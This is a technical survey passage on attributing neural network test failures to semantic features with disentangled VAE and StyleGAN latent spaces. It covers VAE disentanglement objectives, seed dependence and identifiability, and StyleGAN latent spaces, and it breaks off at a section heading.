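# Attributing neural network test failures to semantic features with disentangled VAE and StyleGAN latent spaces

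## What it means to attribute a test failure to a feature

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a label, such as the digit in a handwritten postcode or the breed of a dog. Engineers test one by running it on images whose correct labels they know and counting its errors. Attributing those errors to semantic features means finding the property of the images that makes the network fail. A semantic feature is a property that a person can name and see change, such as the pose of a head, the lighting of a scene, or the thickness of a pen stroke. The tested model is the network being examined, which the software testing literature calls the system under test.

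Many recent methods rely on generative models, which make new images from lists of numbers. If one number controlled only stroke thickness, an engineer could raise it, run the tested model on the new image and see whether thickness affects the output. Existing generative models separate features this way only approximately, so an engineer also needs a way to check how well a given generative model does it.

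### Why a list of errors is not a diagnosis

Overall accuracy is of little help in finding the cause of a failure. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) point out in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* that global metrics can rank competing classifiers but cannot identify the kinds of input on which each one fails. People are also rather bad at working out what misclassified images have in common by looking at them.

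In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed fifteen computer science students sets of 20 photographs of a single kind of object, such as trains, giraffes or broccoli, with the recognition model's errors marked. For each set, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did worse. The researchers then collected photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object. When the sets were random samples of errors, 35% of the descriptions the researchers could check were correct. When the sets came from algorithms that group similar-looking errors, the figure was 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, though only Domino's improvement was statistically significant. The study is small, and specialists might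 do better in their own field, but recognizing the objects in these photographs took no special training.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group that the algorithms produced, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms' preference for errors is responsible. In their example, an algorithm may group the snowy stop signs that the model missed and leave out the many that it detected, so that snow looks like the cause of the errors even though the model detects signs in snow well.

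The wrong labels are also a poor guide to why a network failed, because one cause can produce many kinds of error and errors of one kind can have separate causes. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), engineers inspect groups of errors from a network that classifies gaze direction. In some groups the pupil is barely visible, and in others the gaze is close to the boundary between two classes. Another group shows eyes looking at the middle centre, a direction the network never learned to detect, and these images received several wrong labels. A later method in the same line of work, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), still needs an engineer to identify the cause by eye, and its evaluation tests whether 5, 10 or 15 images are enough to do so.

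A feature-level failure report gives the engineer a claim to check, with evidence, that the tested model fails when a named feature takes certain values, rather than just a set of images. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. It tested a classifier with 99.8% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Three of the researchers labelled digits by hand to choose features, then looked for a formula that tracked each one. They dropped smoothness because no formula tracked their ratings of it, and kept boldness, discontinuity and rotation. A search program then produced altered versions of the digit 5, placed each on a map according to two of these features, and recorded the share of failures in every cell. The classifier was very likely to fail on thin, left-leaning 5s.

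A developer can act on that, for instance by collecting more thin, left-leaning digits. However, the shares do not estimate how often the classifier would fail in use, because the search kept the failing and nearly failing images and altered those further. The feature names can also be imprecise. Zohdinasab and colleagues measured boldness by counting light pixels, so a long stroke scores higher than a short one from the same pen. The count correlated with their own ratings at 0.67.

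### An invented example: thick strokes and slanted digits

Suppose an engineer generates 1,000 digits, 200 of them with thick strokes, and the tested model misclassifies 40 of the thick digits and 10 of the others. The failure rate is 20% (40/200) for thick digits and 1.25% (10/800) for the rest.

The comparison needs all 1,000 digits. From the errors alone, the engineer would know only that 80% of them are thick. If 800 of the 1,000 digits had been thick, thick digits would have failed no more often than the others, since 40 failures in 800 and 10 in 200 are both 5%. With the numbers as given, thick digits fail sixteen times as often as the others, so a report naming stroke thickness looks well founded.

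Now suppose that 180 of the 200 thick digits also slant, while only 40 of the other 800 do. The table shows two ways the same 50 failures could have happened.

| Group | Digits | Failures if thickness is the cause | Failures if slant is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick and slanted | 180 | 36 | 40 |
| Thick and upright | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Thinner and slanted | 40 | 1 | 9 |
| Thinner and upright | 760 | 9 | 1 |

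In both columns, 40 thick digits and 10 others fail, so an engineer who recorded only thickness sees the same two failure rates, 20% and 1.25%, in each column and cannot tell whether thickness or slant is responsible. Recording slant as well would help here, although the comparison would then rest on small groups, such as the 20 upright thick digits. If every thick digit slanted and no other digit did, counting failures could not separate the effects of the two features. Other features that the engineer did not consider could also be responsible.

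To test whether thickness causes failures, an engineer can thicken a digit's strokes, leave everything else unchanged, and run the tested model on both versions. Suppose the engineer does this to 100 upright, thinner digits that the model classifies correctly. If about 20 of them now fail, thickness is causing failures. If hardly any do, the high failure rate among thick digits came from something that usually accompanies thickness, and the engineer could next try slanting the same 100 digits.

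### Generators, latent codes and directions

Such pairs of images hardly ever occur in collected data, so testers make them with a generator. A generator *G* turns a latent code *z*, a list of numbers, into an image *G*(*z*). The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Most of the generators discussed here come from two kinds of generative model.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder, its generator, that rebuilds the image from the code. It is trained to rebuild images accurately while keeping the codes close to a simple probability distribution, so the decoder can also turn a code drawn at random from that distribution into a plausible image.

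A generative adversarial network (GAN) does not need an encoder. Its generator makes images from random codes. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a trade-off between VAEs and GANs. VAEs have a more interpretable structure but tend to produce low-quality images, while conventional GANs mix features together in their latent space. StyleGAN, a GAN with several successive latent spaces, separates features better.

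A direction *v* is a way of changing a latent code, along one dimension or along a mix of several. Moving a distance *a* along it gives a new image, *G*(*z* + *av*). When the move is meant to alter one feature and leave the rest of the image alone, it is a single-feature edit. Write *fail*(*x*) = 1 if the tested model misclassifies image *x*, and 0 otherwise. The effect of the edit is then the average, over many codes, of

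*fail*(*G*(*z* + *av*)) − *fail*(*G*(*z*)).

The correlation in the invented example is the failure rate among thick digits minus the rate among the others, or 18.75 percentage points. It differs from the effect of the edit because it compares different digits rather than the same digit before and after editing.

A generator alone does not get an engineer from one quantity to the other. Chen and colleagues complain that existing test generators often change lighting, texture and the object itself together, so they uncover failures without showing which change caused them.

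### When counting and editing disagree

The difference matters in practice, as Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They trained two classifiers to label faces as male or female and tested them on photographs of members of parliament from Scandinavian and African countries. Both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in an earlier study of the same kind. Counting errors by group would lead an engineer to add more photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data.

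The researchers then used a StyleGAN2 generator to make 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, varying skin colour, hair length and gender within each set. Human annotators rated every image because the generator did not always produce the requested attributes. After discarding unrealistic and ambiguous faces, and those of children and teenagers, the researchers estimated the effect of each attribute on the classifiers' errors, holding the others constant. Gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible one. They argue that hair length and skin colour are correlated in the parliamentary photographs, which include very few light-skinned women with short hair, so errors due to short hair looked like errors due to dark skin. If so, the training data needed more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

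I would put more weight on the disagreement between the two methods than on the finding that skin colour hardly matters.

The edits also changed attributes they were not meant to change. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, probably because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have one. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed only after the annotation was complete. A classifier could use earrings as a cue and do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which might hide a real effect of skin colour.

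### Disentanglement and completeness

Stroke thickness has the same difficulty, even on digits. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) measures thickness with a program that enlarges the image, converts it to black and white, finds the centre line of the stroke, and doubles the average distance from that line to the nearest edge. The program measures slant as the angle of sideways shear needed to make the digit upright. Researchers still use these measures to check edited digits, as in *LeapFactual* (2025).

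Castro and colleagues trained a type of GAN on a mixture of ordinary, artificially thinned and artificially thickened digits, chosen at random so that thickness would be largely independent of other features. One latent dimension came to track thickness, but it also tracked height, because thicker digits tend to be taller. An engineer who raised that dimension and saw the tested model fail would not know whether the thicker stroke or the taller digit was responsible.

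*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) provides the usual vocabulary for this problem. Factors of variation are the independent ways in which the images in a dataset differ, whether or not anyone has named them. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent dimension captures at most one factor. Completeness is the degree to which a single dimension captures each factor. If a representation is fully disentangled and complete, each factor has its own dimension, and any remaining dimensions capture no factor. For faces, one dimension might control hairstyle, another eye colour and another expression.

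A latent space can have either property without the other. The dimension that varies with both thickness and height is a failure of disentanglement, because a test failure found by changing it can't be attributed to either feature alone. Incompleteness causes a less obvious problem. If three dimensions each control part of a feature, an engineer who changes only one may underestimate the feature's effect on the tested model. Some features are hard to represent in one dimension. Eastwood and Williams give the example of an object rotating through a full circle, where several dimensions came to resemble the sine and cosine of the angle.

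*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes disentanglement as a change in one factor of the image leading to a change in one factor of the code. A tester does the reverse, changing the code and looking at the image. Meeting the 2018 description does not guarantee that changing one factor of the code will change only one factor of the image, so Castro and colleagues measured the generated digits themselves.

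No one should expect perfect disentanglement. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets whose factors the researchers fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues, who work with StyleGAN, accept that its latent space cannot be perfectly disentangled.

Attributing a test failure to a feature depends on whether the latent direction changes only that feature and whether that feature causes the failure. Changing only the thickness of a digit may have no effect on the tested model, even if many of the digits it gets wrong are thick. And if a direction reliably makes the model fail but changes height as well as thickness, attributing the failure to thickness may be wrong.

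Engineers first train or obtain a generator whose latent space separates features reasonably well. They name each latent direction for the feature it controls and measure what else it changes. They then rank the features by their effect on the tested model, search for harmful combinations, and separate features that can change the correct answer from those that cannot. Finally, they confirm the suspected cause, repair the model, and use the resulting report in an argument about the system's risk.

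## Training a VAE whose dimensions follow separate factors

An engineer who wants to thicken a digit's strokes without changing the rest of the image needs a latent dimension that controls only thickness. The ordinary VAE objective does not require one, so since 2017 researchers have modified it to encourage each dimension to follow a separate factor of variation. The modified versions succeed on some training runs and fail on others, so the engineer also has to check which dimensions follow a single factor.

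### The VAE objective and its variants

For an image *x*, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent dimension *j*. These define a normal distribution *q*(*z*|*x*), from which training draws a random code for the decoder. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average, over all training images, of

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The term on the left is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the codes for one image with a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), the prior, in which the dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Dimension *j* contributes

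½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

A dimension adds nothing to the penalty if the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for it on every image, but the dimension then carries no information. Any dimension that helps to rebuild images therefore adds to the penalty.

Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), this restricts how much information the code can hold and encourages its dimensions to be independent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed where the independence comes from. Let *q*(*z*) be the distribution of codes over the whole training set, and *q*(*z*ⱼ) the distribution of dimension *j* alone. Then

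log [*q*(*z*|*x*)/*p*(*z*)] = log [*q*(*z*|*x*)/*q*(*z*)] + log [*q*(*z*)/∏*q*(*z*ⱼ)] + log [∏*q*(*z*ⱼ)/*p*(*z*)],

because the added terms cancel. Averaging over images and their codes gives

average KL = *I*(*x*; *z*) + TC(*z*) + Σ KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ)).

The mutual information *I*(*x*; *z*) is the amount of information that a code contains about its image. The total correlation TC(*z*) measures how much the dimensions depend on one another, and is zero when they are independent. The dimension-wise KL measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior. The variants differ in the weight they give to each part:

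| Model | Mutual information | Total correlation | Dimension-wise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |

β-TCVAE is Chen, Li and colleagues' own method. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018) proposed in *Disentangling by Factorising*, keeps the VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation, so the two methods have the same objective when β = 1 + γ. They estimate the total correlation differently, since computing it exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Kim and Mnih shuffle the values of each dimension separately among a batch of codes, which destroys any dependence between dimensions, and train a discriminator to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. They calculate the total correlation from the discriminator's output. Chen, Li and colleagues use a weighted estimate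 from each batch, which is biased but needs no extra network.

### Why independence should help, and what it costs

Suppose thickness and slant vary independently in the training digits. If one dimension follows thickness and another follows a mixture of thickness and slant, each dimension's value helps predict the other's, and the total correlation is above zero. If each feature has its own dimension, the total correlation is zero. Kim and Mnih point out that it is also zero for an encoder that ignores the image, so the code must also hold enough information to rebuild the image.

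β-VAE has this problem because it also penalises mutual information. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) reports the most extreme case. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the β-VAE had a reconstruction error of 19.58, against 10.16 for an ordinary VAE, and only one of its dimensions still carried information.

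β-TCVAE avoids the extra penalty on mutual information, and Chen, Li and colleagues found that it gave a better trade-off than β-VAE. Removing the mutual information term altogether made no significant difference in their tests, though *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes its role as controversial. Image quality can suffer all the same. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, trained each model with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's random starting point. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on black, the average reconstruction error rose from 3.68 for the VAE to 6.39 for β-TCVAE. On 3D Shapes, which contains rendered objects in a coloured room, it rose only from 10.47 to 11.54.

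Blur may cause the tested model to fail regardless of which feature the tester changed. Comparing two generated images, rather than a generated image with a photograph, removes much of this effect.

### Reading a latent traversal

A latent traversal shows what each dimension does. An engineer encodes an image, changes one number of its code in steps, and lays out the decoded images in a row, with one row per dimension. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) include one in *Input Distribution Coverage*, which uses VAE dimensions to measure how many combinations of features a test set covers. They trained a six-dimensional VAE on dSprites, whose images differ in five factors. In their traversal, the centre column repeats the starting image, an ellipse in the middle of the frame. The ellipse moves horizontally along the top row and vertically along the second. Its size, rotation and shape change in the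 following rows. The images in the bottom row, for the sixth dimension, are all alike.

The VAE does not use this last dimension. Its KL divergence is 0.0014, about a thousandth of the other dimensions' values. Dola and colleagues say this divergence compares the dimension's values over the whole training set with the prior. That comparison could mislead, because training also pushes the overall distribution of useful dimensions towards the prior. Suppose a dimension tracks horizontal position, its means are normally distributed around 0 across images with variance 0.99, and the encoder adds noise of variance 0.01 to each mean. The values over the whole dataset then match the prior exactly, so their KL divergence from it is zero. But the average KL divergence for single images is ½(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01), or about 2.3.

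The average over single images is therefore the safer test, and Lang and colleagues use it. In a 15-dimensional VAE they trained on MNIST, seven dimensions averaged about 8 and the other eight about 0.003.

Unused dimensions are harmless, but a VAE that misses a factor can hide a cause of failure. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE, trained on the same white shapes, that represented horizontal position, vertical position and size in three dimensions but did not represent rotation. A tester using it would not discover if rotating the shapes made the tested model fail.

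A row can also show more than one feature changing. In one β-TCVAE that Chen, Li and colleagues trained on CelebA, the same dimension added a moustache in one direction and glasses in the other. One dimension of Lang and colleagues' MNIST model turned a slanted 1 into a 3, changing both slant and curvature. If the tested model changed its answer along that dimension, the new answer might well be correct. Kim and Mnih regard traversals as useful for noticing that a model has failed to separate factors, but too slow and subjective for comparing models reliably.

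### Why images alone cannot reveal the right axes

Suppose that thickness and slant, on suitable scales, are independent normal variables *z*₁ and *z*₂ with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a decoder draws the right digit from any pair of values. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. *u*₁ and *u*₂ therefore have the same distribution as *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the total correlation is zero on either pair of axes. A different decoder could take *u*₁ and *u*₂, rotate them back and draw the same digits equally often. But raising *u*₁ by 1 raises both thickness and slant by 0.71, and you couldn't tell from any number of unlabelled digits that the axes were wrong.

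*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, proves that for any code *z* with two or more independent dimensions, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, while ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for every *i* and *j*. Changing any dimension of *z* then changes every dimension of *f*(*z*). Both codes fit the same images, so a method trained only on images cannot distinguish them, and whatever representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one. The result also holds for distributions without the normal distribution's symmetry. For example, one can convert uniform variables to normal ones, rotate them and convert them back.

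The theorem rules out a guarantee of success for arbitrary data and models. A model can still succeed if it has a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) and the data match that bias. VAEs have such a bias, and Saha and colleagues attribute the success of VAEs to the encoder's use of separate, uncorrelated noise for each dimension.

The digit example shows how this could work. If rebuilding a digit takes more precision in thickness than in slant, the encoder should add less noise to thickness. It can do this on the original axes because it sets each variance separately. On the rotated axes, the same noise would be correlated between *u*₁ and *u*₂, which the encoder cannot produce. The original axes therefore allow better reconstruction. If both features need equal precision, the noise is the same on either pair of axes and the original axes lose this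 advantage.

### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues also measured how well these preferences work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets with known factors, and scored how well each model separated the factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor penalty strength often outscored one with a good penalty strength because it had a luckier seed.

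An engineer without labels has no reliable way to tell which training runs happened to separate the factors well. Reconstruction error, the KL term and estimated total correlation showed no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. A method and penalty strength chosen on one dataset and used on another did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, emphasises that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

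The study also found that stronger penalties made the randomly drawn codes more independent, but for most methods made the encoder's means more dependent on one another. This matters for testing because a tester who starts from a real image normally uses the means as the image's code.

Chen, Li and colleagues had already seen some of this variation. β-TCVAE had the best median score in their comparison, but half of its runs could still do poorly. A single traversal in a paper is therefore weak evidence of what another engineer will get from the same method.

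### Fixing the axes with extra information

One way around the theorem is weak supervision with pairs of images that differ in few factors. Two digits that differ only in thickness have codes that differ only in *z*₁ on the original axes, but in both *u*₁ and *u*₂ on the rotated ones. Requiring only one number in the code to change therefore rules out the rotated axes. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used a task of this kind that also names the factor. Their models received two images and had to redraw one with a specified factor, such as shape, copied from the other. The models they chose to examine closely typically had alignment scores above 0.95 on Eastwood and Williams's scale, where 1 is perfect.

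Labels can also help after training. Saha and colleagues encode a set of images that share one factor's value and differ in everything else, then find the direction in which their codes vary least. For digits of equal thickness, that direction would be the thickness axis, even if it runs diagonally through the latent space. For an autoencoder called AVAE on the 3D Shapes dataset, measuring along these directions instead of the original dimensions raised the mutual information gap from 0.08 to 0.67. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when each factor has one dimension or direction that holds much more information about it than any other does.

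A smaller set of labels might be enough if they are only used to choose between training runs. Higgins et al. suggested using weakly labelled data to tune β. For digits, the Morpho-MNIST program described earlier can measure thickness and slant without human labelling.

Auxiliary variables, such as the class of an image or the time when a camera recorded it, can also help separate the factors. Suppose that among the 1s thickness has variance 2 and slant has variance 0.5, and that the ratio of the variances differs for other digits. Thickness and slant remain independent among the 1s, but the covariance of the rotated axes *u*₁ and *u*₂ becomes (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75. A method that requires independence within every class would therefore reject the rotated axes. If thickness and slant had equal variances within every class, knowing the class would not help. Researchers in nonlinear independent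 component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, have proved that auxiliary variables can identify the factors under suitable conditions.

Kim and Mnih object that labels are expensive, sometimes inconsistent, and liable to omit factors that people find hard to identify. The last objection matters most to a tester, who is often looking for a cause that nobody anticipated. It matters less if the labels are only used to choose a good training run, since that run may also contain useful dimensions the labels don't cover.

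### Correlated factors and unseen combinations

So far thickness and slant have been independent over the whole dataset, but in real data they may be correlated, and a total correlation penalty can then push the VAE towards the wrong axes. Suppose thickness and slant are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. A code with one dimension for each has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.22. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the total correlation is zero. The penalty is therefore lower for a code with one dimension that makes digits thicker and more slanted together, and another that makes them more slanted but thinner.

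Chen, Li and colleagues tested uneven sampling with computer-generated faces that differed only in the horizontal and vertical angle of the head. They compared uniform, independent angles with three less even distributions, including one in which the angles were correlated. β-TCVAE could still separate the angles under every distribution, but it was less likely to do so overall when some poses were more common than others. The most common pose was only four times as likely as the rarest, so a dataset in which nearly all thick digits slant would be a much harder test.

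A VAE with well-separated dimensions may still fail on new combinations of factors. Montero and colleagues removed all images with a square in the right half of the frame from the dSprites training set, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Given a square on the right, their models typically drew a different shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. This happened partly because the encoder gave the unfamiliar images codes close to those of familiar ones. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made the same kind of mistake.

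The models did correctly combine floor and wall colours they had never seen together. Montero and colleagues explain that floor and wall colour affect separate pixels, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels. Thickness and slant also affect the same pixels, so a tester should be wary of thick, slanted digits from a VAE that saw hardly any in training. If the decoder draws an 8 instead of a thick, slanted 3, the tested model may be correct to classify the image as an 8.

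Chen, Li and colleagues are more optimistic about unusual combinations, and suggest that β-TCVAE can generate rare faces such as women with moustaches. Their evidence is a set of example images, which does not show how often the decoder succeeds.

### Which dimensions recur across seeds

Two methods from 2026 deal with the dependence on seeds more directly. Lang and colleagues combine earlier objectives in bfVAE, which minimises

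reconstruction error + β|KL − *C*| + γ TC(*z*).

The target *C* sets how much information the code should hold. It starts at zero and rises during training, so the model does not have to keep reducing the KL term, which would worsen image quality. On MNIST, bfVAE had a reconstruction error of 3.10, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary VAE and 3.46 for FactorVAE. On CelebA, its error was slightly higher than theirs, but it used 14 dimensions, while the VAE used 10 and FactorVAE used 8.

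Lang and colleagues train each model ten times, or five times on CelebA, and align the runs before interpreting them, because the dimension that controls slant may be number 3 in one run and number 10 in another. They keep every run and use the one with the most informative dimensions as a reference. For each dimension, they record how much each pixel varies along a traversal, averaged over many images. They then pair the two dimensions, one from each run, whose pixel maps correlate most strongly, and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold.

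Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, count how many dimensions actually recur. Their method, entropy-ordered flows, uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts an image into a code of the same length and back without losing information. An ordinary flow has the rotation problem in full. They add a penalty

λ(Σ log ‖*J*ᵢ‖ − log |det *J*|),

where *J*ᵢ lists how fast each pixel changes along dimension *i*, and *J* is the matrix with these lists as its columns. The penalty is zero when the lists are all perpendicular to one another. Suppose thickening and slanting a digit produce perpendicular pixel changes *a* and *b*. Along the rotated axes the changes are (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2, whose dot product is (‖*b*‖² − ‖*a*‖²)/2. They are perpendicular only if *a* and *b* have the same length, so in most cases the penalty favours the original axes.

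Galperin and Köthe matched dimensions between pairs of runs on CelebA faces reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, by comparing the pixel changes each dimension produced at the same training images. They counted a dimension as stable if the squared cosine of the angle between its directions of change in the two runs averaged at least 0.5. The table gives the average number of stable dimensions per pair of runs after 300 epochs (passes through the training data).

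| Model | Dimensions | Stable dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow (λ = 1) | 2,352 | 121 |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 15.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 10.3 |
| β-VAE | 32 | 9.7 |
| Ordinary flow | 2,352 | 0 |

The entropy-ordered flow reached 154 when trained for 500 epochs. FactorVAE used only about 20 of its 32 dimensions, and most of those 20 apparently recurred, so it looks better if the unused dimensions are left out. However, Galperin and Köthe had tuned each VAE for the largest number of stable dimensions, and an engineer using default settings might get fewer.

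A dimension can recur without following a nameable feature. Some of the flow's stable dimensions control head pose or eye gaze, but others control wave-like patterns in the background. Principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the directions of greatest variance in the pixels, yielded 653 stable components on the same faces. On 3D Shapes, the flow in the table scored 0.15 on the mutual information gap, about half of β-TCVAE's 0.31. Entropy-ordered flows are also a poor choice for handwritten digits at present, because it is difficult to map separate classes to a single normal distribution with a flow.

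### Choosing dimensions for testing

A tester should train the same VAE with several seeds and keep only the dimensions that recur. Ten runs, as in most of Lang and colleagues' experiments, is a reasonable starting point when training takes little compute. The latent space should have more dimensions than the expected number of factors, since the VAE can leave the surplus unused. In each run, the tester discards dimensions whose KL divergence from the prior, computed for each image and then averaged, is close to zero.

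The tester then matches the remaining dimensions across runs by comparing their effects on the same starting images. Lang and colleagues pair leftover dimensions at random so that they can average results over runs, but a tester should discard any dimension without a good match. The number of runs a dimension must appear in is a matter of judgement, though a majority seems a sensible minimum. The tester should also check each dimension's direction, because raising its value may thicken strokes in one run and thin them in another.

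If changing one of the surviving dimensions makes the tested model fail, the tester can repeat the edit with the matching dimension from another run. A failure that appears with only one generator may be due to flaws in that generator. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks because every run learned from the same images. For instance, all ten VAEs may learn the same mixture of thickness and height that Castro and colleagues found in their GAN.

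## Finding and naming directions in a StyleGAN

Testing a photo classifier usually requires sharper images than a VAE can produce. StyleGAN2 generates realistic images of cars and faces, with faces at up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its training has no total correlation penalty to push features into separate dimensions, so engineers search the trained generator's latent spaces for directions that change one feature.

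### From a random code to an image

Most GANs feed the random code into the first layer of the generator. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a different design, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, revised as StyleGAN2. It makes an image in three steps:

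1. A mapping network of eight layers converts a random code *z* into an intermediate code *w*.
2. Each layer of the network that draws the image has its own affine map, which multiplies *w* by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The result is that layer's style values.
3. The drawing network starts from a 4 by 4 grid that is the same for every image and enlarges it in stages. At each layer, the style values scale the feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image.

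For a 1,024-pixel model, the latent spaces have these sizes:

| Space | Dimensions | What a code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | Random input from a normal distribution |
| W | 512 | One intermediate code, shared by all layers |
| W+ | 9,216 | A separate intermediate code for each of 18 layers |
| S (StyleSpace) | 9,088 | One style value for each feature map entering a layer |

Each dimension of S is a style channel. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that 3,040 of them affect only colour, because they act where the generator converts feature maps into red, green and blue. The other 6,048 scale the feature maps that later layers use to build the image.

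Scaling one map has a small effect on the others. Let *m*ᵢⱼₖ be the weight connecting input map *i* to output map *j* at position *k* of the layer's filter, and let *s*ᵢ be the style value for map *i*. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, StyleGAN2 replaces the weight with

*s*ᵢ*m*ᵢⱼₖ / √Σ(*s*ᵢ*m*ᵢⱼₖ)²,

where the sum runs over all *i* and *k*. Suppose a layer has two input maps, a single filter position and weights of 1. With both style values at 1, the new weights are both 0.71. Raising the first style value to 3 changes them to 0.95 and 0.32, so the second map now counts for less. With hundreds of input maps the loss to each is usually slight, but even a single-channel edit changes the balance of its whole layer.

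In the 2018 study, copying style values from one generated face to another showed what different layers control. The coarse layers, at resolutions of 4 to 8 pixels, carried over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses. The middle layers (16 to 32 pixels) carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The fine layers, from 64 pixels up, mainly changed the colour scheme and fine texture. StyleGAN also adds random noise at each layer, which determines details such as the position of individual hairs. Unless a tester keeps this noise fixed when making an edited pair, the two images will differ in more than the edit.

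StyleGAN uses a mapping network because codes in Z come from a fixed normal distribution. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. The generator then has to bend the relationship between codes and features so that no code in Z produces one. W has no fixed distribution, so it can keep hair length and gender on straight axes and leave the region for long-haired men empty. Karras and colleagues argue that training favours this arrangement because it makes realistic images easier to generate. However, a tester who moves a code into the empty region makes the generator produce a kind of image it was not trained to produce.

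Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that S separates features even better than W. Changing one dimension of W alters the style values of every layer, whereas a style channel scales only one feature map. In a face model, they found 1,871 channels that each consistently affected one region of the image. Different channels controlled whether the ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

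### Where the name comes from

A direction is of little use in a failure report until someone names it. Methods for finding and naming directions differ in what the engineer must provide and where the name comes from.

| Method | What the engineer provides | Source of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Separating hyperplane | Thousands of labelled images, or a classifier to label them | The label |
| Principal components | Nothing in advance | A person looking at the edits |
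| Channel ranking | 10 to 30 example images | The person who chose the examples |
| Text direction | A description and a neutral alternative | The description |
| Image analysis models | A model that locates parts of the image | The part or measurement |
| Vision-language model | Images before and after an edit | The model's description of the change |

### Labelled images and examples

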